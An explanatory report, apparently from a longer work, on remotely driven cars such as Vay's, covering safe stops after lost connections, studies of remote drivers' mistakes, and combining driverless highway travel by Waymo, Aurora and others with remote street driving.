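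### Moving the car after it has stopped

A car that stops as planned can still block traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists incidents in which driverless cars did this, even though they have far better fallbacks than a simple remotely driven car. In one incident, several cars stopped close together in travel lanes and could not clear the road. In another, reported at a Californian hearing in 2024, a driverless car blocked emergency vehicles during a mass shooting.

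Someone then has to get the car moving again. *Automated vehicles* (2026) uses a tree of yes-or-no questions to work through what can happen after a stop, and concludes that both remote staff and people who can go to the car seem indispensable while automated fleets are growing. With remotely driven cars, the remote staff need the same connection that has just failed. The driver can carry on if it returns after a few seconds, but if the car has stopped in a dead spot, an employee has to travel to it, so the company has to keep enough people nearby.

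A large network failure would be much worse than one car losing its connection. The blog post *vay deployment of tele driven cars* (2024) raises the possibility that every car in a fleet would stop in its lane at once and block emergency vehicles, perhaps just after an earthquake. A self-driving car could keep driving through the same failure, though it might get stuck later if it needed help from a remote assistant.

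### Allowing remote driving only where the car can stop safely

Companies usually decide where to offer remote driving by measuring the network. In 2026, Brettin and colleagues proposed instead allowing it only in conditions where the car could carry out a proper minimal risk maneuver without the connection.

Their main example is a construction site where an automated car hands over to a remote driver. There would be little reason to call the remote driver if the automated system could handle the site. A system that can't handle it would be a poor backup, since it would have to perform the maneuver in conditions it wasn't designed for.

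The proposed solution is a separate on-board system that only has to stop the car safely. It would need to work in more conditions than the automated system, but it wouldn't have to complete a trip. At the construction site, it would have to recognize the workers and the temporary lanes well enough to stop without hitting anyone or surprising the driver behind. The remote driver could take the car through the site only if the system could do that.

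Another example in the paper is a highway in Berlin with an 80 km/h limit. The automated system drives in dry weather. When it rains, a remote driver takes over, because the stopping system also works in rain. Neither system works in snow, so the authorities might allow the service in summer but not in winter, however good the mobile coverage is.

The rule moves the main safety requirement from the network to the car. A company can test its own brakes, sensors and software, but it can't control cell towers or how many other people are using them. Good coverage would still matter, but only to keep the stops rare.

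The drawback is that remote driving can no longer be used where automation can't drive. Brettin and colleagues would consider exceptions for cases such as a passenger in immediate danger, but not for ordinary trips. They also concede that their stopping system would be Level 4, since no driver is available to take over from it.

The blog post about Vay applied the same reasoning to the company's existing cars, arguing that they are Level 4 because they must control themselves while stopping. That goes further than SAE's text, which treats stopping in the lane as "failure mitigation" and leaves it outside the levels. Under that text, a company can avoid building a Level 4 system by having its cars stop in their lane. BSI's guide to remote driving, which Brettin and colleagues quote, describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios" and calls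 for some on-board self-driving capability.

Each improvement in the fallback adds another part of a self-driving car, which weakens the case for remote driving as a shortcut. A hard stop requires only brakes, following a corridor also requires steering, and pulling over requires most of the perception and prediction that a driverless car uses.

If the connection fails when the car is halfway through an unprotected left turn, the car may have to judge the oncoming traffic and the crosswalk by itself to finish the turn safely, which was the remote driver's job. The stopping system would still be easier to build than a full driverless system, because it has to drive for only a few seconds and its routes can be planned to avoid difficult places, but it must be able to take over at any point on the route.

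### What operators say

Operators reply that they make lost connections rare and keep speeds low enough to handle those that occur. Vay tells customers that network trouble triggers a "safe, controlled stop," and that the German testing organization TÜV SÜD has assessed its system. Hans and colleagues, who wrote their article for the company, add that the car turns on its hazard lights as it slows down, but they don't mention it pulling over.

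Stopping is less dangerous at low speed. At 30 km/h, a following driver who takes 2 seconds to react needs a gap of 17 m, compared with 28 m at 50 km/h. Vay also doesn't drive cars remotely on highways, where stopping is most dangerous.

Vay chooses its streets partly by their network coverage. Proving directly that a connection almost never fails would take a huge amount of driving, so the company's method for approving new areas uses a model to predict the failure rate. Vay's drivers also learn where the signal tends to be weak.

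Tests in southeast England support Vay's use of several mobile networks at once. Obiodu, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *DSM-MoC as Baseline*, measured several networks from a car over more than 800 km of driving. In theory, a car that always used the best network would have beaten the best single network by up to 28 percentage points on their measure of delay. With equipment the team built to switch between two networks, the typical web page loaded 12% faster than on the better of the two. But these were 4G phones loading web pages, which is much less demanding than sending live video from a car.

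But Fezeu and colleagues concluded that extra networks reduce the worst delays without fundamentally solving the problem. Ole Hans, a safety specialist at Vay, and his co-authors write in their 2026 proposal that redundant links can't guarantee a connection.

Publishing how often connections fail would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but neither Vay's safety page nor the article by Hans and colleagues gives a rate. Hans and Adamy's study covers 14,292 km of remote driving in Las Vegas, but it excludes interventions caused by technical failures, so it can't be used to calculate one either.

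The connection would have to fail very rarely for remote driving to be as safe as human driving. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 2.34 injury crashes per million kilometers, or one per 427,000 km. If one in 100 sudden stops injured someone, a connection that failed once every 4,270 km would cause as many injury crashes as human drivers have in total, even if the remote driver made no mistakes. The example trip includes 6 km of streets, so that is one failure in about 710 trips. To keep these crashes to a tenth of the human rate, the connection could fail only once in about 7,100 trips. These estimates are rough because the one-in-100 figure is an assumption, and gentle stops on slow streets might injure people much less often.

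Even a network that meets the industry's target might not be reliable enough. Obiodu and colleagues list a reliability target of 99.999% for teleoperated driving. If we treat this as a share of time, the connection would be down for an average of 9 ms during the 15 minutes of street driving on the example trip. But the downtime wouldn't be spread evenly over trips. If each failure lasted 3 seconds, one would occur every 333 trips on average. A fleet about as busy as Waymo's, with 4,000 cars making 18 trips a day each, would have 216 failures a day.

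Hans and Adamy's study covered 14,292 km, which would be too short to show that connections fail less often than the limit of one in 7,100 trips, even if none had failed. By the 3/*n* rule, that distance without a failure would show only that failures happen less than once every 4,764 km. The limit corresponds to one failure per 42,700 km, and a company would need about 128,000 km without a failure to show a lower rate. A hundred cars, each driven remotely for 50 km a day, would cover that distance in less than a month.

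## How well remote drivers drive

Remote drivers make mistakes even when the connection works well, because they have to judge speed and distance from video, without feeling the car move. The best evidence on how well they do this comes from Vay's training drives in Las Vegas, where safety drivers in the cars stepped in 183 times to correct the remote driver.

### What the driver can't feel

A driver in a car feels how strongly it is braking and adjusts the pedal pressure without thinking, but a remote driver has to judge the braking from a screen. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, note that drivers normally also feel the slope of the road and the car's speed. On a downhill approach to a stop sign, a remote driver may not notice the slope until the car fails to slow down as expected.

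Flat screens also make it harder to judge depth. Hans and Adamy add that an unnatural camera position can distort the driver's sense of scale. The side screens restore some peripheral vision, but the driver can't lean forward to see past a parked van.

Vay replaces some of the missing information with a steering wheel that pushes back against the driver's hands and a screen that displays the forces from braking and cornering. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a more elaborate station with a moving seat platform that also passes on the car's vibrations. The driver still feels the movement late, because the data must first cross the network.

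More information doesn't always help remote drivers, and in experiments by Mutzenich (2022), people understood a remote scene less well when they also had a rear-view picture. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024) compared a camera at eye level with one on the roof. The 148 participants finished most tasks faster with the roof camera and found the driving less demanding, but crashed just as often.

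### 183 interventions in 14,292 km

Hans and Adamy followed 25 trainees for up to 800 km each between August 2023 and December 2024. The trainees told the safety driver what they were about to do. The safety driver took over if the car did something else, broke a traffic rule or got into a potentially unsafe situation. The researchers later classified each takeover from video.

The 183 interventions equal 1.28 per 100 km, or one every 78 km. On the streets of the example trip, a safety driver would have to intervene about once every 13 trips.

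Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, break down the same interventions by cause. The last two columns convert their percentages into the average distance between mistakes:

| Mistake | Cases | Under 200 km of experience | 200 to 800 km of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting late to other road users or obstacles | 69 | every 84 km | every 508 km |
| Leaving the lane | 41 | every 122 km | every 1,451 km |
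| Braking too late for a sign or signal | 35 | every 153 km | every 1,270 km |
| Misjudging a light that was turning red | 14 | not given | not given |
| Other | 24 | not given | not given |

Most drivers who braked too late had seen the sign or signal. In 25 of the 27 cases involving beginners, the driver called it out and then didn't brake hard enough. Lane departures were mostly to the left, and 44% happened below 6 mph (10 km/h), often in turns or at intersections. Mistakes at changing traffic lights mostly happened at higher speeds, when the driver had little time to decide whether to stop.

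Probably few of the mistakes would have led to a collision. The paper reports 104 cases in which other people would have had to react, but not in an emergency, or the car would have committed a minor violation such as failing to stop at a stop sign. Inexperienced drivers had 22 cases that were more serious, in which others would have had to make an emergency maneuver or the car would have committed a severe violation such as running a red light. One further case carried a significant chance of minor damage to the car, and another a significant chance of major damage.

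Two likely collisions in 14,292 km would still be a poor record, since human drivers nationally have about one reported crash every 490,000 km. But the comparison is rough because the remote drivers were trainees and people rarely report damage as minor as a scratched mirror. Hans and Adamy also caution that nobody knows what would have happened if the safety driver had waited longer to intervene.

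Interventions fell steeply over the first 400 km and leveled off between 400 and 500 km. Drivers with more than 200 km of experience left their lane about one-twelfth as often as beginners, but reacted late to other road users only one-sixth as often. They apparently learned to handle the car faster than to deal with other road users, which is the harder part of city driving.

The real learning curve may be less steep than the measured one, because only 18 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 200 km and only 16 beyond 500 km. If the weakest trainees dropped out, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. Safety drivers may also have become more patient with trainees they had come to trust.

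### Stopping at the line

Hans and Adamy also looked for harsh maneuvers that might precede an intervention. This analysis covered 2,644 km by 20 drivers, including some drives with nobody in the car. The drivers braked harder than 2.5 m/s² 558 times, or once every 4.7 km. Braking at 2.5 m/s² is well short of emergency braking, but it can still surprise the driver behind.

When remote drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, they were going faster than 12 mph (19 km/h) in 89% of cases, and 94% of these events ended in a sudden stop. In other cases, they overcompensated by braking harder than the situation required, usually before an intersection.

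In a questionnaire, 11 of 19 remote drivers named braking as a challenge, making it the most common answer. One said it was hard to find the right pedal pressure for a gentle stop. More experienced drivers had developed techniques, such as lifting off the accelerator a few meters before it seemed necessary, or lining up a stopping-distance marker on the screen with the stop line. A driver with more than 3,000 km of experience described braking as "second nature."

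Hans and Adamy didn't record the same people driving the same Kia from inside the car. Without that baseline, their data can't show how much of the harsh braking comes from remote driving rather than from Las Vegas traffic or the electric car's quick response.

The conditions were also favorable. The drivers worked only in dry daylight on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, and NVIDIA's *Driving Mobility Forward, Vay Brings Advanced Automotive Solutions to Roads* gave the cars' top speed in December 2024 as 26 mph (42 km/h). The 183 interventions exclude those that followed a technical failure or another road user's mistake, so the safety drivers must have intervened more than 183 times. Vay employs Hans and supported the research. On the other hand, certified drivers should do better than these trainees.

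### Does it help to know the streets?

In a companion study, *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025) followed 14 of Vay's remote drivers over 24,221.5 km. Abrupt steering, braking and acceleration became less common up to about 600 km of experience, then leveled off or rose slightly between 800 and 1,000 km. Average speed settled at 21 to 25 km/h after about 400 km. That range includes the 24 km/h assumed for the example trip, so an experienced remote driver wouldn't make the trip noticeably slower.

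The researchers also tested whether drivers need training for particular streets. Ten drivers without this training covered about 1,670 km, and 13 with it covered about 1,833 km. The trained group made a harsh left turn or correction every 110 km, compared with every 19 km for the untrained group. When they braked harshly, both groups braked about equally hard.

Familiarity with the streets could explain much of the difference between the trained and untrained drivers. The trained drivers worked on only 9 km of streets and drove each stretch about 200 times on average, while the untrained drivers had an area with 1,767 km of streets. The roads could also explain much of the difference. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that differences in traffic and road design may have skewed the comparison.

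Another test compared two kinds of street training. One group learned its route section by section, and the other practiced typical scenarios. The first group braked less often and more gently. Its harsh braking events averaged 2.89 m/s², compared with 3.08 m/s² for the second group. But drivers with more than 500 km of experience accounted for 77% of the first group's distance and 9% of the second's, so experience alone might explain the result.

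Hans and colleagues recommend scenario training, with detailed preparation for difficult places such as the Las Vegas Strip. This seems sensible, though the evidence is weak. The remote drivers whom Hardin, Salvini and colleagues interviewed for *How well do drivers adapt to remote operation?* also considered local knowledge essential, partly because it let them anticipate complex intersections and areas with poor signal.

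### Experiments outside Vay

Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues compared ordinary and remote driving in *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving*. When driving remotely, people drove more slowly but strayed further from the middle of the lane and reversed the steering more often. In a slalom around cones, they turned the wheel further, which threw the car harder from side to side. They also preferred lighter steering, so copying the feel of a real car exactly may not be the best design.

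Remote drivers may not realize how much they are compensating for delay. In *Operating in the Unknown*, 18 people drove a real car remotely around a track while the researchers secretly added up to 340 ms of delay. The drivers adapted about as much as people who knew about the delay. A company therefore shouldn't rely on its drivers to report a slow connection.

Rougher driving matters more in a taxi than in Vay's rental cars, which are usually empty when driven remotely. Hans and colleagues cite a study in which remote driving tended to make passengers more motion sick.

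Much less is known about fatigue. *Beyond safety drivers* predicts that remote driving will be about as demanding as air traffic control, and cites research showing that stress slows people's reactions and makes their movements less accurate. But it calls for studies of remote drivers themselves, and the Vay papers don't compare driving at the start of a shift with driving at the end.

### Taking over a moving or stopped car

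All the Vay drivers controlled the car from the start of the drive, whereas a remote driver who backs up an automated system has to connect to a car already in trouble and work out what is going on.

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with experts. The car sends an alert while performing a minimal risk maneuver. The operator connects and assesses the scene, then takes over once the car has reached a safe state, which usually means it has stopped. If the operator needs another 20 seconds, the stopped car blocks the road for longer but doesn't travel any further.

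A remote driver has much less time to take over when the car is moving. The closest measurements come from drivers sitting inside automated cars, who needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 m in 2.72 seconds and 275 m in 19.79 seconds.

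Those drivers could already see and feel the road, while a remote driver starts without either, so a remote driver probably needs at least as long to take over as they did. Connecting the remote driver well before the handover and letting them watch the road first would be safer, but the company would have to pay for that time too.

### The crash record with nobody on board

Vay has operated in Las Vegas without safety drivers since January 2024 and had 175 cars there by May 2026, according to 105.7 Maxima's *Vay Grows Remote Driving Rental Fleet to 175 Cars in Las Vegas* (2026). Vay's *In this edition* (2026) reports more than 50,000 customer trips, but not the distance driven remotely or the number of crashes. The number of trips is a poor measure of that distance because remote drivers only deliver and collect the cars, and customers drive them during the rental.

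Suppose each of the 50,000 rentals involved 4 km of remote driving, or 200,000 km in total. By the 3/*n* rule, a record of that length without an injury crash would still be consistent with a rate more than six times the human benchmark. Ruling out a rate above the benchmark would require about 26 km of remote driving per rental, which is very long for a delivery in a service area made up mostly of central Las Vegas. So 50,000 trips without an injury crash couldn't show that Vay is as safe as ordinary drivers.

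At least one serious mistake has become public. In the spring of 2026, a taxi's dashcam recorded a Vay car crossing in front of it near the Sphere, apparently against a red light. The taxi driver, who had two passengers, braked in time. Vay blamed human error and ruled out a technical failure, but refused to give further details, according to Hoodline's *Vegas Cabbie* (2026), summarizing a report by the broadcaster FOX5. One near miss isn't enough to estimate how often such mistakes happen, but safety drivers had to correct mistakes of this kind during training.

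Other services provide no better evidence. Tesla's staff drive its cars remotely only at low speed. According to Walford, the company has filed a federal report of a crash classified as a remote operator collision, but a crash rate can't be calculated here either without knowing how far Tesla's staff have driven remotely.

### What a fair comparison would need

A company could settle the question of how well its remote drivers drive by publishing the distance its cars have driven remotely with nobody on board and the number of crashes over that distance that injured someone or set off an airbag. The number should include crashes that followed a lost connection. Any comparison with ordinary drivers should use the same streets and times of day, because slow daytime driving would look safe compared with a citywide average.

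Vay (2026) argues that its approach addresses the main causes of fatal crashes. Its drivers work without phones or other distractions, take scheduled breaks and are continuously monitored. Its chief executive, Thomas von der Ohe, told 105.7 Maxima that they "can't speed." These are advantages over the average motorist, but they mostly come from employing and supervising professionals, so a taxi company could get most of them with drivers in the car.

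The effect of driving from a desk instead of from inside the car is easier to measure. The company could have the same drivers cover the same streets both remotely and from inside the car, in random order, and count harsh braking. At the rate Hans and Adamy found, about 2,000 km of each kind of driving would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in harsh braking. The company would need somewhat more driving if a few drivers caused most of the events, but a dozen drivers could still finish in a few weeks.

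### Training drivers and deciding when they are ready

Vay already has most of what a good training program needs. Trainees first qualify as safety drivers, then practice on private ground, where they learn emergency braking, swerving and stopping after a lost connection. They move on to public streets with a trainer, and later with a safety driver. Vay's *How we train our Remote Drivers for safety* also lists night driving, regular performance reviews and yearly recertification.

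The studies suggest several additions:

- **Stopping practice:** trainees should stop at a line again and again, from different speeds, on slopes and with varying delay, before they drive in traffic.
- **Enough supervised distance:** 500 km is a reasonable minimum, since improvement levels off around there. At the trainees' average speeds, it takes about 24 hours of driving.
- **Tests of attention:** Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, paused driving videos and asked people what was happening and what might happen next. A trainer could use the same exercise to check whether a trainee has noticed the cyclist behind the bus.
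- **Monitoring by hour of the shift:** a company could set its breaks by finding out when harsh braking and late reactions start to increase.

Trainees shouldn't qualify as remote drivers on distance alone. By the 3/*n* rule, a trainee who drives 500 km without an intervention could still need one as often as every 167 km. Harsh braking is a more useful measure for individual drivers because it happens often enough to show a trend within days.

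A remote driver isn't ready to work without a safety driver if they:

- call out stop signs and red lights but still stop beyond the line, or avoid doing so only by braking hard
- drift out of the lane in slow turns, or need several corrections to get through them
- wait for the safety driver's prompt before reacting to a pedestrian or a merging car
- drive well on familiar streets but much worse on new ones within the service area
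- speed up for a yellow light when they could stop comfortably
- keep the same speed when the delay on the screen rises.

A certified driver who shows the same signs should return to supervised driving. The company should also review the video of every red light violation, because even one can kill someone and Hans and Adamy found no clear drop in these violations as drivers gained experience.

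## Driverless on the highway, remotely driven on the streets

Vay's remote drivers work at street speeds, and highway automation ends at the exit, so a company could combine the two. A remote driver would drive the car through the streets to the highway, the car would drive itself to the exit, and a remote driver would take over from there. Nobody on board would have to drive on the example trip.

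The highway system would have to be Level 4, because a Level 3 car relies on someone to take over on request, and a remote driver would be poorly suited to that. Within about 10 seconds, they would have to connect, understand the scene and steer a car moving at 100 km/h, using delayed video.

### Handing over at the ramp

The first handover is easier because the car is still moving slowly. As the remote driver approaches the on-ramp, the highway system checks its sensors, the weather and its position on the map. If a check fails, the remote driver can park or stay on the streets. The highway system should take over before the merge, because with a total control delay of half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 m before a remote driver's command takes effect.

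At the exit, the car arrives at speed and needs a driver by a fixed time. A cautious procedure might look like this, with illustrative times:

1. **Request:** two minutes before the exit, or about 3.3 km away, the car asks the control center for a driver.
2. **Connection test:** the car starts sending video and measures the delay. If the delay is too long for the streets ahead, the car tries another network or chooses another exit.
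3. **Watching:** the remote driver watches the road for at least 30 seconds, while the car covers another 830 m.
4. **Exit:** the car leaves the highway by itself and brakes on the ramp.
5. **Transfer:** once the car has stopped or slowed to walking pace, the driver accepts control. The computer keeps driving until then, so the car is never without a driver.
6. **Backup:** the computer stays ready to stop the car if the connection fails.

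The highway system therefore has to handle the ramp as well, including any queue at the traffic light at the bottom.

### When no remote driver is free

A car that can't get a remote driver has fewer options the closer it comes to the exit. Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h for the last 5 km gains only 45 seconds. The car could continue to the next exit, but turning back usually means crossing city streets, which requires a driver. If it stops on the ramp, it blocks the cars behind, and the shoulder is a dangerous place to leave a passenger.

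The company could rent a parking area beside each exit, where cars could pull in without crossing traffic. That might work at a few busy exits, but it would be expensive across a whole city, and passengers wouldn't like waiting there.

Reserving a driver before the car enters the highway would be better. But on the example trip, the highway takes 6 minutes and each street section takes 7.5, so a driver who hands over one car at the on-ramp can't finish a street section with another car before the first one reaches its exit. The company would need a pool of drivers, with priority for cars already on the highway. A shortage would then mostly mean longer waits for pick-up, which is annoying but safe.

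### How many cars one driver can serve

The example trip needs a remote driver for 15 of its 21 minutes, so one driver can serve at most 21 ÷ 15 = 1.4 cars. More generally:

cars per driver = 1 + (highway time ÷ street time)

The table keeps the same 15 minutes of streets and changes only the highway distance, at 100 km/h:

| Highway distance | Highway time | Share of trip needing a remote driver | Most vehicles per driver |
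|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 km (example trip) | 6 min | 71% | 1.4 |
| 50 km | 30 min | 33% | 3 |
| 400 km (freight run) | 4 h | 6% | 17 |
| 1,600 km (freight run) | 16 h | 1.5% | 65 |

These are upper limits, reached only if each car needs a driver exactly when one becomes free. In practice, several cars will sometimes need drivers at once. Suppose 100 taxis make the example trip repeatedly, each starting at a random time. On average, 71 of them need a driver, but the company would need 82 drivers to have enough 99% of the time, or one for every 1.2 cars. With 10 taxis, it would need 10 drivers to meet the same target, because all 10 cars would be on the streets at once 3.5% of the time.

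If each taxi has to drive another 3 km of streets empty to reach its next passenger, a remote driver is needed for 22.5 of every 28.5 minutes, and the upper limit falls from 1.4 cars per driver to less than 1.3.

For 100 trucks on the 400 km run, the same calculation gives 12 drivers, or about 8 trucks each. The company could probably manage with fewer drivers, since a truck can wait in a yard for a few minutes without causing problems. But trucks may be slow in city traffic and awkward to maneuver at a warehouse. If driving on the streets took 30 minutes instead of 15, the upper limit would fall from 17 trucks per driver to 9.

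### Starsky Robotics

An American start-up, Starsky Robotics, tried this combination with trucks. Its founder, Seltz-Axmacher (2020), writes in *The End of Starsky Robotics* that he became obsessed with driverless trucks in 2015 and started the company. By his account, Starsky had the first street-legal vehicle in 2016 to do real work for money without a person behind the wheel.

The Drive's *Starsky Robotics Unveils a Self-Driving Truck That Could Kill Uber Subsidiary Otto* describes how Starsky fitted existing trucks with actuators for the accelerator, brakes and steering, along with cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Truck drivers in a control center would take over for the first and last mile. Seltz-Axmacher left out lidar because he didn't want to depend on "technology that doesn't exist yet."

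In 2019, a Starsky truck drove on a public highway in Florida with nobody inside. The company closed the following year after failing to raise more money. Seltz-Axmacher still believed in the approach and mainly blamed bad timing, saying investors had lost patience with promised breakthroughs in AI. As a founder, he may prefer that explanation. Starsky never ran a regular driverless service, so its failure is weak evidence about whether combining driverless highway travel with remote driving on streets could work.

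### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Driverless trucks now carry freight on regular routes in the southern United States. Aurora's trucks first ran between Dallas–Fort Worth and Houston, and had covered more than 100,000 driverless miles (160,000 km) by the time the company added a 600-mile (970 km) route from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. In February 2026, Aurora (2026) announced it was expanding to 10 routes, including a 1,000-mile (1,600 km) route between Fort Worth and Phoenix.

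Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) reports that Aurora's total had reached 440,000 miles (708,000 km) by June, and that the freight carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. Aurora launched its second generation of trucks in July. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

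The new trucks can run without an observer on board. Earlier ones carried an observer as a safeguard, according to *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, so someone was probably in the cab for many of those 440,000 miles. The truck makers PACCAR and Volvo were still deciding in July whether to allow their vehicles to run without an observer.

The record is also short. California opened its roads to driverless heavy trucks in April 2026, but a company must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to start service, according to Fredly (2026) in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Through June, Aurora had driven fewer than 500,000 driverless miles in total.

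Other companies are further behind or publish less. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the fall and that the founder of Kodiak, another truck developer, is putting highways first.

Aurora's remote staff cannot steer its trucks, so they cannot drive them on the streets. One alternative to remote driving is to use depots beside the highway. A local driver brings a trailer from the warehouse to a depot, and a driverless truck hauls it to another depot near the destination. A second local driver then takes it to the customer. Nobody has to take control of a moving truck, and the trailer can wait until a driver is free. But the company has to pay for the land, and swapping trucks takes time at both ends.

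Aurora also wants its trucks to drive directly to customers. In February it promised to automate the mapping of new customer sites and to serve them during 2026. The trucks would then drive themselves on the last few streets. This is easier than running a city taxi service because the company can choose the streets in advance and avoid difficult turns, whereas a taxi passenger can ask to go almost anywhere.

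### Are highways the easy part?

Highway traffic all moves in the same direction, with no crossings and few pedestrians. For most of the journey, the car only has to stay in its lane, keep its distance and sometimes change lanes. Paxton writes that trucking looks straightforward to automate for this reason, but describes the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects.

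One difficulty is speed. A car needs almost three times the distance to stop from 100 km/h as from 50 km/h, so its sensors have to recognize a stopped car or a fallen ladder from much further away. Trucks need even more room. A loaded truck braking at 4 m/s² from 100 km/h travels about 96 m after the brakes take hold.

A highway also has fewer safe places to stop. On a city street, a car that can't handle a situation can often wait in its lane for advice from a remote assistant. On a highway, waiting in the lane is as dangerous as stopping there after a lost connection, and the shoulder may be narrow, occupied or closed.

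Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 over a problem of this kind. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane it might be unable to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

Construction zones are another problem because the road no longer matches the car's map. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* points out that these zones lack the predictability freeways are designed to have. Cones may guide traffic across painted lane lines, and a closed lane can look open. People may also be on foot beside fast traffic, which the car rarely encounters elsewhere on a highway.

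### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in November 2025, after years of driving on city streets. The service began in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and later expanded to Miami and Austin. Police1 reported that passengers could ride 45 miles (72 km) on US 101 from near San Francisco City Hall to San Jose's airport. That distance would take 43 minutes at 100 km/h, compared with three hours on streets at 24 km/h.

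The first problems became public in spring 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes six cases in April when its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes.

The filing gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause reflects a hard trade-off, because braking or swerving at highway speed is also dangerous, and the software has to compare risks instead of stopping whenever something looks odd.

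Waymo stopped using freeways the day after the Bay Area incidents but kept operating on surface streets, as FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* confirmed. It recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered these zones. According to the filing, Waymo returned to freeways on June 25, while Sataua reports that rides came back gradually from late July, perhaps because Waymo resumed driving there before it resumed carrying passengers.

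The update didn't solve the problem. Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 6, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

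On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to ban its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and passenger service. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, quoted by Rivers, called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The order became public on November 17, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway service in all five areas. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

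Waymo then recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. At the end of November, its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, but it has set no timetable, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

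Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. It hasn't published a freeway crash rate that outsiders can compare with human driving, since its main safety comparison covers only surface streets. The incidents therefore don't prove that its cars crash more than people do on freeways. But a car that enters a closed lane at speed could kill a construction worker, and the DMV didn't have to wait for a death before acting.

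City streets are also difficult for driverless cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a second recall in November, over how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic at intersections. Waymo had already updated the software for that problem. Federal regulators were also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school, and cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, most of which happened after the company said it had installed a fix.

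Waymo's freeway trouble may come partly from inexperience, because it had been carrying passengers on freeways for only about a year. Aurora started on highways instead and worked toward customers' streets. The two companies' experience suggests that ordinary highway driving is easier than city driving, but rare events can be harder to handle on highways because stopping there is dangerous.

A remote driver could help a car through a construction zone on a street at 20 km/h, but would be much less useful at highway speed. The highway system would have to recognize construction zones there and slow down by itself. If construction closed the planned exit, the car would have to find another one, and the remote driver would have a longer drive through the streets.

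### Why freight suits the combination better than city passengers

A remote driver can serve the most cars when trips are long. Even the 72 km highway ride to San Jose's airport, with 15 minutes of street driving, would allow at most 3.9 cars per driver. To reach 10 cars per driver with the same street time, the highway section would have to be 225 km long. Few city taxi trips are close to that length, but many freight routes are longer.

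Freight companies save time as well as a driver's wages. American truckers may drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest, while a 1,600 km run takes 16 hours at 100 km/h. An automated truck needs to stop only for fuel and inspections. In its *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Aurora described its El Paso route as notoriously hard to staff and difficult for one driver to complete in a day.

Freight is also more flexible than taxi service. A company can send trucks out at night, spread arrivals so that they don't all need drivers at once, and leave a trailer in a yard if a driver is late. Taxi passengers tend to want rides at the same times and expect to leave within minutes. Having them change vehicles at a depot beside the highway would make a taxi ride more like a bus connection.

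The combination could still suit some passenger services, such as a shuttle between an airport and a distant town. With 100 km of highway and 5 minutes of street driving, one remote driver could serve up to 13 vehicles. The company could choose a few stops close to the exits, reserve remote drivers and build a safe waiting area at each end.

Remote driving of heavy trucks would need its own safety evidence before a freight company relied on it, because Vay's data come from small electric cars, which are much easier to stop and to steer around corners than a truck with a long trailer. Having local drivers take over the trailers at a depot avoids this problem. Since one local driver can move several trailers a day, replacing local drivers with remote ones may save little.

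## Remote advice to driverless cars, and how many people it takes

On the example trip, a remote driver would be busy for 15 of the 21 minutes. A driverless taxi needs a person only when it sends a request, and Waymo's remote assistants usually handle a request in seconds. A company can therefore run far more driverless taxis than it has remote assistants, as long as the requests don't all arrive at once.

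### One request, from question to answer

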